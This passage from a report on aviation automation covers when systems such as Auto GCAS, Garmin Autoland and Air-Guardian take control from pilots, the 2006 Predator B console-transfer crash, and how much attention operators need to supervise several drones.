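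| Type of error | What happens | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed but acts when it doesn't need to | Minor | Once in 1,000 flight hours when cruising over mountains |
| Erroneous activation | A fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map, causes a recovery that creates a danger of collision | Hazardous | Once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route |
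| Failed recovery | The system tries to avoid the ground but hits it | Catastrophic | Once in 1,000 hours |

A failed recovery, which is catastrophic, is allowed a hundred times as often as an erroneous activation, which is hazardous. This is because an aircraft in a failed recovery was about to crash anyway, whereas an erroneous activation endangers people who were safe.

LeClair and colleagues combine these risks in a "risk ratio", the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it. A ratio below 1 means the system reduces collisions overall. Suppose that 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system. With it, ten still crash in situations it was not designed for, five crash despite a recovery attempt, and one crashes because the system activated in error. The ratio is 16/100, or 0.16.

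Even when the ratio is good, designers have to look as hard for the collisions their system might cause as for the ones it might prevent. LeClair and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after software reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

The looser limit near airports is harder to defend. LeClair and colleagues borrowed it from the rules for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. But an aircraft close to the ground has the least room to recover from a false maneuver, so the limit there should arguably be stricter. They address this by having the system suppress most activations during takeoff and landing, which reduces the danger but also removes protection in those phases.

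They would also give the pilot an immediate way to disconnect the system. On a clear day, the pilot can probably tell by looking outside that a recovery is unnecessary. In cloud, the pilot has to compare instruments first, and a pilot who disconnects a correct recovery may hit the mountain.

An experimental version flew 53 times, for 61 hours. It avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and rarely interfered in normal flying, but the tests revealed critical deficiencies in its software. Sixty-one hours is also far too short to check the proposed limits. Even if there were no nuisance activations in that time, the result would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once in 20 hours. The study recommends large numbers of randomized simulations instead.

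In light aircraft, designers must also decide what the autopilot does after the recovery. LeClair and colleagues list three options: it can keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, disconnect itself, or return to whatever it was doing before. An automatic disconnect suits a pilot who was distracted, but if the pilot were unconscious, nobody would be flying the aircraft.

### Garmin Autoland and its first emergency

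Garmin's Autoland keeps control until the aircraft is on the ground, unless a pilot cancels it with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button. A passenger or pilot can start it with a button. Garmin, quoted in heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, says that Autoland can also start without anyone pressing the button when it detects that the pilot has become unable to fly. It picks a nearby airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, steers around obstacles and lands. About 1,700 aircraft have it, according to RTTNews' *Garmin Autoland Makes First Real-World Emergency Landing After In-Flight Crisis*.

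Autoland was first used in an emergency on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. AIN (2026) reports that Autoland engaged automatically when the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the cabin air is, passed a set limit. The aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, at 2:19 p.m., and nobody was hurt.

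The automatic radio messages mentioned pilot incapacitation, so early reports suggested that a pilot had collapsed. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later explained that this was standard wording and that both pilots were conscious throughout, "exercising conservative judgement under their emergency command authority". Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* adds that they monitored Autoland and chose to leave it engaged because conditions were complex.

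That account of the crew's choice comes from their employer, the operator. In an early statement reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said only that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that the system activated. The FAA was investigating. If the operator is right, the takeover was a false alarm about the pilots but a correct response to the emergency. Autoland reacted to the thin air in the cabin and could not detect that the masks were working.

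This trigger was still sensible because lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgment before the pilot notices anything wrong. Waiting for the crew to collapse or ask for help could have been fatal. Acting early did little harm because healthy pilots could cancel the automatic response.

The radio message caused a different problem because it reported that a pilot was incapacitated when two pilots were watching the instruments and could have taken over at any moment. A controller who believes nobody is flying may clear the airspace, which does no harm, but may also stop trying to reach the crew. A message such as "Autoland is flying, pilot condition unknown" would have been more accurate.

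This landing shows that a crew may accept a long takeover when the emergency is real and they can end the takeover whenever they want. One landing is not enough to establish how reliable Autoland is.

### An arm band and a helicopter that flies home

In May 2025, the US Army tested a system that, unlike Auto GCAS and Autoland, monitors the pilot's body. *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots* (Mack, 2025) describes the test, which took place in a Black Hawk research helicopter at Fort Eustis. The pilot wore an arm band that monitored vital signs. The team linked it to the helicopter's autonomous flight system so that the helicopter would fly back to its takeoff point if the pilot became incapacitated.

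Lt. Col. Greg Sievers wore the band and flew the scenario with Carl Ott, a fellow test pilot who had commanded Sikorsky's helicopter there in 2018. Ott said it was the first time the Army team had connected a pilot's health to an autonomous flight control system. A ground crew watched live data and video from the helicopter. The Army called the test a success, and Ott suggested that a later version could also alert a medical team to meet the aircraft.

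Ott also called the demonstration "small in scope". It showed that a signal from the arm band could trigger a flight home, but one flight could not establish how often the band would miss a sick pilot or mistake a healthy one for a sick one. The Army's account gives no figures for these errors, and the idea's usefulness depends on how common they are. Sweat, movement and fear all affect vital signs, and a healthy pilot under fire may have a racing heart.

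### Comparing where the pilot and the computer look

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want automation to step in earlier, when a pilot is distracted but still healthy. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2022) describes their system, Air-Guardian, which compares where the pilot looks with the parts of the same scene that most affect a neural network's output. An eye tracker records the pilot's gaze, and an algorithm called VisualBackProp marks the parts that affect the network on a saliency map. Air-Guardian lets the pilot steer when the gaze and the map match, and takes control when they differ.

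The researchers tested Air-Guardian with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor drone. The pilot and the computer received the same images and had to reach a target point. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* reports that Air-Guardian made flights less risky and more likely to reach their target, but it does not give the size of either improvement. The paper found Air-Guardian particularly effective when too much information had distracted the pilot.

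In some cases the "pilot" was another neural network that the researchers had trained to imitate human pilots, and they used its saliency map in place of human eye movements. This is a reasonable way to develop the method, but it can't show how a person would react to losing control without warning. Feedback on Air-Guardian included a request for a clearer indicator, such as a bar on the display, to show when the computer has taken over, which suggests that this reaction matters.

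The bigger difficulty is that a pilot may have a good reason to look somewhere else. The pilot may be watching an aircraft that the network never learned to recognize, and it would be dangerous for the automation to take control at that moment. The system could also miss a real mistake, because the eye tracker would record perfect agreement for a pilot who looked at the right instrument but misunderstood it.

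A difference in attention seems a good reason to ask the pilot a question or highlight part of the display, but a weak reason to take the controls unless the aircraft is also heading into danger.

### Healthy pilots, sick pilots and stubborn ones

Incapacitation is so rare that even a good monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and a monitor catches every case but also raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. In a million hours, it would take control 101 times, and in 100 of those cases the pilot would be fine. (These rates are invented, but any rare condition produces the same pattern.) For half of the takeovers to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million hours.

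Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because it checks the aircraft's path instead of the pilot's health. A healthy, attentive pilot hardly ever flies past the last point at which recovery is possible, so crossing that point is strong evidence that something is wrong. The response is the same whether the pilot has fainted, misread an instrument or become fixed on a target, so the computer doesn't need to identify the cause.

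Auto GCAS also does not take control when a pilot passes out but the aircraft is in no immediate danger. The Air Force told Popular Science of eight losses of consciousness from g-forces in its 2020 fiscal year, and Auto GCAS activated in two of them. Nobody was hurt in the other six, though some of those aircraft were types without the system. A monitor that responded to any loss of consciousness would have taken control in all eight.

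Auto GCAS tests only the aircraft's path, so it does not detect some sick pilots. If a pilot died in level flight over the sea, the system would not act until the fuel ran out and the aircraft came down, and by then there would be no engine power for a climb. A heart monitor would detect the death at once, but it might miss a pilot who is confused or short of oxygen and still has a steady pulse. Autoland's pressure trigger would detect the oxygen shortage but not a stroke. Because each kind of sensor misses some cases, a single-pilot aircraft would probably need several.

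The hardest case is a pilot who is unwell but refuses to give up control. A pilot who is short of oxygen may feel well, press a button to cancel an automatic landing and keep climbing. Pressing the button shows that the pilot is awake, but not that the pilot is thinking clearly. If designers make the system ignore the button, however, they take away a healthy crew's only defense against a false alarm. For example, the pilots of the 737 MAX needed to be able to stop the software permanently.

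A designer could give the pilot more than one chance to show good judgment. When the pilot first cancels a takeover, the system could return control but keep monitoring. If the cabin air was still thin a minute later and the aircraft was not descending, the system could take over again and give the reason. A healthy pilot would have put on a mask or started to descend by then. A confused pilot could keep canceling, so this would not settle every case, but the system could use the pilot's actions after each cancellation as evidence of the pilot's condition. A second pilot, if aboard, could judge that condition much more reliably than any sensor.

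### Why a short takeover is easier to accept

Pilots accept Auto GCAS partly because it acts late. By the time it begins a recovery, most pilots would agree that the aircraft has to pull up, whereas an earlier takeover would interrupt more pilots who had a plan. Acting late also limits the harm from a machine error, since an attempted recovery is unlikely to make things worse for an aircraft that is about to hit the ground.

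The task is also narrow enough to check in advance. Engineers can calculate whether a roll and a 5 g pull will clear a hill, and pilots can try the maneuver in training and confirm that it works. They cannot check every decision in a longer takeover, because a system that flies home or picks an airport has to deal with weather, other traffic, fuel and perhaps an enemy. A conscious pilot may also have information about any of these that the computer lacks.

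Finally, the takeover is brief. In the worked example, it lasts less than ten seconds and leaves the aircraft upright and climbing. The pilot's understanding of the flight is only a little out of date, and the mission can usually continue. Returning control to the pilot is therefore easier than it was on Flight 447, but it isn't always safe. The student over Arizona still needed his instructor to guide him through the flight home.

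Autoland avoids returning control in flight by landing the aircraft, unless the pilot chooses to take over. This is one reason it can be acceptable for Autoland to keep control for so long. Returning control is harder when a helicopter flies itself home after its pilot faints, because the pilot may wake up ten minutes later and want the controls back. The pilot may still be dizzy and not know where the helicopter is, yet be certain of being well enough to fly. A suitable test for MATRIX would be to return one control at a time, but this takes time, so at low altitude it may be wiser for the computer to keep flying and let the pilot choose only the landing site.

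## The 2006 Predator B crash: control passed between two consoles

A transfer of control can cause a crash even when the pilot is healthy and no computer decides who should fly. Early on April 25, 2006, a pilot was flying a Predator B drone from a ground station in Arizona when his control console froze, so he moved to another. A lever on the second console was in the wrong position, which cut off the engine's fuel. The drone glided for about 17 minutes and crashed near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

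The Predator B is a propeller-driven aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that can stay in the air for more than 30 hours. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the one that crashed and paid the manufacturer, General Atomics, to fly and maintain it. The crash was the first accident involving an uncrewed aircraft that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated (NTSB, 2007).

### One lever with two jobs

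The ground station at Libby Army Airfield had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the drone from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. Either console could fly the aircraft, so the second also served as a backup.

The condition lever caused the crash. The levers looked the same on both consoles, but the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains that their functions depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

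| Lever position | On the console that is flying | On the console that runs the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If a pilot switched control to the second console without first moving the lever, the engine would stop.

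A checklist was supposed to prevent this. The pilot had to check that the stability system was on and the ignition was "hot", then set the condition, speed and power levers to match those on the first console. The checklist also required a pilot in each seat, ready to switch control back. CBP's procedures allowed an avionics technician to act as the second pilot.

### Two minutes of contact

The pilots took turns through the night. The accident pilot took over from a colleague at 3:00 a.m. after a normal briefing. Within about half an hour, the lower screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen.

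The pilot told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the ground station. The technician also advised the pilot to switch consoles. The pilot later said that he had checked the stability system and the ignition, the first two items on the checklist. But he was in a "hurry" and did not match the levers or use the checklist, which was available at the console. The technician was in the room but did not take the second seat. At some point the pilot phoned an instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp.

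| Local time | Seconds after transfer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | 0 | Control passes to the second console. |
| 3:32:58 | 1 | The log records the condition lever in the "stop" position. |
| 3:33:01 | 4 | An engine-out warning appears. |
| 3:33:15 | 18 | The camera picture disappears. |
| 3:33:48 | 51 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down. |
| 3:34:11 | 74 | The drone begins a left turn. |
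| 3:35:03 | 126 | The ground station loses all data and video. |

### A running console that seemed dead

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. In a crewed aircraft he would probably have heard and felt the engine stop. On the ground he had only the displays, and the second console was still set up for a camera operator.

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, the console's upper display did not show engine data because a camera operator has no use for it. The lower display showed the engine warning, but among several others and in no order of urgency. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought the drone had lost its satellite link.

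The technician may have been right about the link. Once the engine stopped, the drone ran on its battery and shut down several systems to save power, including satellite communications. He had probably noticed a consequence of the engine failure and taken it for the whole problem.

Recorded data showed that the second console was working, but according to the technician, the pilot said it had locked up too. It was natural to suspect this because the first console had just frozen. The Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed its failure. He would first have had to push the condition lever forward, since the engine could not restart with the fuel valve closed.

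Instead, the crew deliberately cut the radio link. The technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would begin its lost-link program, which flies it automatically when it stops receiving commands. Cutting the link would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen and the engine had been running, but the engine had stopped, and without the link the crew could no longer reopen the fuel valve.

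The instructor arrived shortly afterward, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong positions. He tried to reach the drone from the ground station and from a smaller mobile one nearby, but it had already descended out of radio line of sight.

The crew had more time than they realized. If the drone was at its assigned altitude of 15,000 feet, it was about 11,000 feet above the crash site when the engine stopped. It descended at an average of roughly 650 feet per minute, far more slowly than Air France 447. The radio link would have failed before the drone reached the ground, but the crew gave up some of the time the link had left.

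### What the lost-link program did

When a Predator B lost its link, it normally turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds, skipping the climb if it was already near or above a preset altitude. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away at the preset altitude and followed a stored route until the crew restored contact. The lost-link program could not land the aircraft, so if nobody restored the link, the drone would keep flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

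Radar and recorded data show that the drone began this program, but it had no power to maintain its height. The program could not move the fuel valve. An automatic ignition system might have helped, but it worked only if the satellite system was on, and the drone had turned that off to save its battery when the engine failed.

The program's altitude setting was also too low. The pilot and air traffic controllers expected the drone to climb to 15,000 feet, as it had after earlier lost links. But the pilot who set up the mission had entered 9,000 feet, and nobody raised the setting when the drone moved to an area that needed a higher one. Even with a working engine, the drone could have descended out of its protected airspace, which extended from 14,000 to 16,000 feet.

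On this flight, the setting probably made little difference, because a drone without power could not have stayed at either altitude. Still, the error had gone uncorrected through three changes of pilot, including one at 3:00 with a normal briefing. Pilots taking over a drone need to know what it will do if they lose contact, as well as what it is doing now.

The drone had also turned off its transponder, the radio device that identifies an aircraft and reports its altitude to controllers. Controllers closed the airspace from the ground to 15,000 feet. When a controller asked where the drone was, the pilot did not know. Neither the pilot nor the controller declared an emergency. CBP found the wreckage at about 6:30.

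### The pilot, the checklist and the design

The pilot was 35 and had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. The older model has a simpler engine, and its console has no condition lever. There was no Predator B simulator, so he had trained for five hours on the aircraft itself. He had not completed five parts of the training syllabus, two of which covered handover procedures on the ground and in the air. His records listed no specific training in switching consoles.

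General Atomics asked CBP to approve the pilot before the Air Force representative who reviewed his training had approved him. A CBP official who was still learning the job agreed verbally, on the condition that an instructor be in the ground station whenever the pilot flew. No instructor was there on the night of the crash.

The Board named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable causes. It listed repeated console lockups, poor maintenance by General Atomics and weak oversight by CBP as contributing factors. A log recorded 16 lockups since the previous December. Two happened before takeoff on the evening of the flight, and the technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles in response. The swap allowed the drone to take off, but the Board warned that swapping cards might only move the fault to the backup console.

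The pilot skipped the step that would have kept the engine running. But in July 2004 the crew of a very similar drone, a General Atomics Altair that the US Coast Guard was operating, had also shut down its engine by switching consoles, though they were able to restart it. Two crews made the same mistake within two years, so the design deserves much of the blame. A crew is most likely to need this checklist just after a console has frozen, when they are also most likely to rush.

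The Board's recommendations reflect this. Although its first probable cause was the pilot's omission, its first recommendation was to change the equipment so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident. It made 22 recommendations in all, 17 of them to CBP. The other main ones to CBP were:

- Give urgent faults distinct warnings, in order of priority.
- Provide a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight radio link.
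- Keep the transponder working after an engine failure.
- Plan lost-link routes that avoid people and end in a safe place to crash.
- Have a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, readily available.
- Find and fix the cause of the lockups, and train pilots properly for emergencies.

### What changed afterward

A simple safeguard proposed after the crash would prevent the ground station from transferring control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would have prevented the engine shutdown. In October 2007, the Board could not tell how well the change was progressing because CBP and General Atomics had not yet released the design details it had requested.

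Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that General Atomics later changed its hardware and software to eliminate accidental shutdowns, but they do not describe the changes. In 2012 they surveyed 39 pilots and camera operators, out of fewer than 100 people then working with these drones.

| Statement about the respondent's aircraft or organization | Agreed | Undecided | Disagreed |
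|---|---|---|---|
| It has measures to prevent accidental engine shutdown | 34 | 2 | 3 |
| It gives adequate visual warnings of critical faults | 28 | 5 | 6 |
| It gives adequate audible warnings of critical faults | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| It can restart the engine without a link to the ground | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| A backup pilot must be readily available | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| The controls reflect modern research on how people use equipment | 13 | 5 | 21 |

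Concannon worked for General Atomics, and the survey measured opinions, not how the equipment performed. But most of the crews thought the controls were poorly designed, so they were not simply praising their employers' work. Their answers suggest that General Atomics had dealt with the specific fault more successfully than with the console design that had allowed it.

Blocking the transfer until the levers match also leaves a pilot whose first console has frozen without working controls in the meantime, so the station needs to show which lever is wrong. Another option is to let the second console take over but keep the engine at its current setting until the pilot moves the lever to match. The engine would keep running even if the pilot forgot the checklist, but the pilot would have to understand why the lever had no effect at first.

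### Passing a helicopter between ground stations

Two transfers of control took place that night at Libby. At 3:00 the pilots changed places at the same console, so the levers stayed where they were, and nothing went wrong. At 3:32 the same pilot stayed in charge but switched to the levers on the other console, and the engine stopped. The spoken exchange that pilots use to confirm who is flying would not have helped, because no one was in doubt about who was flying. A safe transfer also requires the controls to match the aircraft's state, and at 3:32 they did not.

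Airbus recently tested transferring control between ground stations with the MQ-72C, an uncrewed cargo version of the UH-72 Lakota helicopter it is developing for the US Marine Corps. Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026), a company press release from October 28, describes the September flights in Grand Prairie, Texas. Operators with a portable tablet, more than 20 kilometers from the main team, took control of the aircraft, ordered a series of automated maneuvers, and then returned control to the main ground station.

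The aircraft was probably not a finished MQ-72C. The program's fourth test, in April, used an Airbus H145 helicopter, according to Seapower's *Airbus and Lakota Connector Partners Successfully Execute Fourth Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). Shephard Media's *Airbus outlines Logistics Connector plan and partners with L3Harris* reports that Airbus is aiming for a flyable prototype by 2028. The October release does not mention whether a safety pilot was aboard. A safety pilot was aboard for five demonstrations to the US Army but never touched the controls, according to Udinmwen's *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters* (2026).

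Airbus also does not explain in the release how the two teams confirmed each handover. The receiving operator may have had to accept control, or the main station may simply have released it. Airbus does not say whether the software compares the stations' settings before a handover, which station has priority if both send commands, or what the helicopter does if the link fails during a handover.

An accidental engine shutdown like the one in Arizona seems less likely with the tablets, because their operators ordered automated maneuvers instead of working the engine controls. The stations may also share much of their software. According to Seapower, Parry Labs supplies a ground station that can run on equipment of different sizes, including a Marine Corps tablet.

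The Predator's 9,000-foot setting is a more relevant warning. An operator 20 kilometers away could take over a helicopter whose lost-link route suited the previous operator's area but was wrong for the new one, and not notice until the link failed. Airbus could test for this by giving the two stations conflicting settings before a handover, or by cutting the link during the handover. It could then publish what the operators saw and what the helicopter did.

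## One crew directing several uncrewed aircraft

The ground operators in the Black Hawk trials managed only one aircraft. Military planners want one person to direct several, sometimes while flying another aircraft. That person has to divide their attention as well as sustain it. An operator who is looking closely at one drone isn't watching the others, so even a diligent operator can miss a fault.

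### Apache crews and their drones

The US Army pairs its AH-64 Apache attack helicopters with drones so that crews can see a target before they come within its range. An Apache has a crew of two. The pilot usually flies from the back seat, while the copilot-gunner in front operates the sensors and weapons, and often the drone.

A NATO standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, defines five levels of interoperability, which specify how much of a drone another crew can use.

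| Level | What the crew can do | What others still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's video or data secondhand, through another station | Fly the drone and point its camera |
| 2 | Receive video and data directly from the drone | Fly the drone and point its camera |
| 3 | Also control the camera or other payload | Fly the drone |
| 4 | Also control the drone's flight, except launch and landing | Launch and land it |
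| 5 | Control everything, including launch and landing | Nothing |

The newest Apache, the AH-64E, can work at level 4 with the Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone. A ground crew launches the Gray Eagle, passes control to the helicopter and takes it back for the landing. That requires two transfers between control stations, the kind that went wrong with the Predator B in Arizona.

The levels describe what a crew can control, but they are a poor guide to how busy the crew will be. At level 3, a gunner keeping the camera on a moving truck may have little time for anything else. At level 4, the same gunner might order the drone to circle a village and then ignore it for several minutes.

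Experiments with people directing several vehicles suggest that crews have little attention to spare. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reviews a 2011 study in which one operator controlled four vehicles in undemanding conditions. The operator's workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, especially when the operator had to communicate. Other researchers found that a second vehicle helped people track targets, but three or more were hard to manage.

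Operators may also neglect their drones when an unrelated task gets busy. This is a particular concern for an Apache crew, who may be busiest with something unrelated to the drone, such as coming under fire or flying close to trees. But we can't infer from the experiments how many drones an Apache crew could handle, because the crew has two people to share the work and must also fly and fight with the helicopter.

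The Army expects pilots of its future helicopters to do more of this work. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot who also acts as a "mission manager", taking in data from scattered sensors, communicating with other forces and directing small drones launched from aircraft in flight. To test the computer aids such a pilot would need, this report for the Army recommends using realistic scenarios that include rare and difficult cases, and combining several measures of workload and situation awareness.

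They also want methods for testing all the aids in a cockpit together, since aids that work well separately may give conflicting information. Their two worked examples are an aid for landing to pick up troops and an aid for commanding drones. A crew might need both on the same approach, and testing either one alone would not show how they compete for the pilot's attention.

### What a fighter pilot commands

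The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly with its crewed fighters. The F-22 and F-35 have only one seat, so their pilots cannot hand control of the drones to another crew member. Military Times (2026) describes the pilot as a mission commander, while software aboard each drone handles navigation and maneuvering.

*An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) explains that that software has two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy carries out tactics. The Air Force can therefore change the tactics software without altering the safety-critical flight controls.

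The pilot gives fairly broad orders. Army Recognition reports that an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for the new ones, to fly to waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a similar flight in which the pilot used a tablet. The mission software works out the details. For example, Shield AI says its software can reroute a drone around a no-fly zone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

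In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same statement, however, General Dale White says the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

These statements are compatible if the pilot approves a particular shot and the drone performs the steps. But the Air Force's statement does not specify how broad the parameters may be. They could be narrow, such as one identified aircraft within the next ten seconds, or broad, such as any hostile aircraft in an area for the next half hour. With broad parameters, the pilot would make the decision long before the shot and without seeing the target. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 also made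 a human decision, but did not realize that the order would fire a missile.

### Flight tests and purchases in late 2026

In early October, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new drones, Anduril's YFQ-44A, for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot gave high-level orders and the drone's software carried out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside the new drones during the summer without controlling them. The October flight involved only one drone, so it provides little evidence about whether a pilot can divide attention among several.

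*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that the drones had flown together using Shield AI's software and practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The YFQ-44A had already fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that General Atomics' new drone, the YFQ-42, had launched a missile.

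The Air Force awarded production contracts for both drones in June, before all these tests were finished. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* (U.S. Air Force) gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September the service was planning at least 500 by 2032. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first of Anduril's drones, called the Fury, had left the company's Ohio production line by the end of July. The total budget request for fiscal 2027 is about $2.37 billion.

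The Air Force is buying the mission software separately from the drones. Six companies can compete to supply it, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Factories are already building the drones, so pilots don't yet know which software's behavior they will have to learn to predict.

Frequent software updates could make it harder for pilots to predict what a drone will do. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the drones, wants pilots to be able to criticize the software after a flight and get an improved version the next day. This would fix faults quickly, but each update could invalidate some of what pilots had learned about the drone's behavior. Jensen's unit wants debriefing tools that explain in "pilot language" what a drone did and why. Pilots would also need to know before takeoff what had changed since their last flight.

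### Measuring trust in an AI-flown fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program tried to measure whether pilots trust AI enough to turn their attention to other work. The program is best known for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew under AI control in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots were aboard, and DARPA said they did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That is good evidence about the software, but not about how quickly the pilots could have taken over.

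The program used a different aircraft, an L-29 jet trainer operated by the University of Iowa, to study pilots' trust in automation. Researchers tracked a pilot's gaze and physical responses while the pilot managed a simulated battle from the cockpit. A pilot who trusts the automation should spend more time on the battle and less time checking what the aircraft is doing.

Where pilots look is useful evidence of their trust in a system, because they may say they trust it and still keep checking it. But a pilot whose trust is justified and one who is complacent would both watch the battle instead of the uncrewed aircraft. To tell them apart, researchers would have to make the automation fail occasionally and see whether the pilot noticed.

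### How many aircraft one person can manage

The standard estimate comes from robotics research by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in the early 2000s. It needs two quantities. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to serve it. The number of vehicles one person can manage, called the fan-out, is:

*N* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

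While one vehicle works alone, the operator has time to serve *NT*/*IT* others. The "+ 1" counts the vehicle that is working alone.

Suppose a drone can search for six minutes by itself and then needs 90 seconds of the operator's attention. The formula gives 6/1.5 + 1, or five drones. The operator attends to each in turn and gets back to the first exactly when its six minutes run out.

This schedule leaves no time for anything else. Mary Cummings and her colleagues later added waiting time to the estimate, because a drone may have to wait while the operator serves another or fails to notice that it needs help. If the operator in the example takes 30 seconds to notice each request, each drone effectively needs two minutes, and the limit falls to four drones. A helicopter pilot who can give the drones only half of each minute takes three minutes to do 90 seconds of work, so the limit falls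 to three drones, even if the pilot notices every request at once.

The estimate fails when several drones need help at the same time. Suppose jamming makes all five drones lose their position, and each can fly safely for only two minutes without help. The operator starts on the first immediately, the second after 90 seconds, and the third after three minutes, so only two of the five get help in time.

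To plan for such an emergency, a designer could replace the six-minute neglect time in the formula with the two-minute limit. The result is 2/1.5 + 1, or about 2.3, so the operator could handle two drones. Alternatively, the designer could give each drone a safe way to wait, such as circling. If all five could circle for six minutes, the operator would reach the last one just in time.

The risk of simultaneous failures depends on whether the drones fail for separate reasons. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each of the five has a 1% chance of needing urgent help in any ten-minute period. If their problems are independent, three or more will need help in the same period about once in 100,000 periods. But if a jammer, a storm or a software error affects all five once in 1,000 periods, the operator will be overloaded about a hundred times as often. Drones of the same type, running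 the same software in the same airspace, are likely to share many of their problems.

### Four quiet hours

The formula treats an operator's idle time as room for more drones, but an operator with little to do may stop paying attention. Cummings and her colleagues tested this in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

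Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid at least partial attention for most of the session. The second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session. This person returned to the task at intervals and gave the automation just enough help.

The result is encouraging for long drone shifts, because operators may be able to check regularly even if constant attention is unrealistic. Whether regular checks are enough depends on how fast things can go wrong. An operator who looks every ten minutes may supervise a slow search well, but will usually be too late for a drone that would be lost after two minutes without help. Such a drone needs an alarm that interrupts the operator and identifies the problem. The Predator's single warning tone did not identify the problem.

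One four-hour session also can't show whether complacency grows over months of quiet shifts.

### Four ways to share a decision

Rebensky's team studied the opposite situation, in which the operator is busy throughout. In their 2022 experiment, each participant worked with four simulated drones on five-minute missions to find a safe route for a convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers, and the participant and drones had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones found about 92% of the targets and labeled about 92% of those correctly.

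Every participant tried four arrangements. In "manual", the person labeled every target. In "advice", the drone suggested a label, but the person had to select one. In "consent", the drone filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it. In "veto", the drone labeled the target and closed the case, and the person could correct the label afterward. The results cover 41 people.

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
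|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

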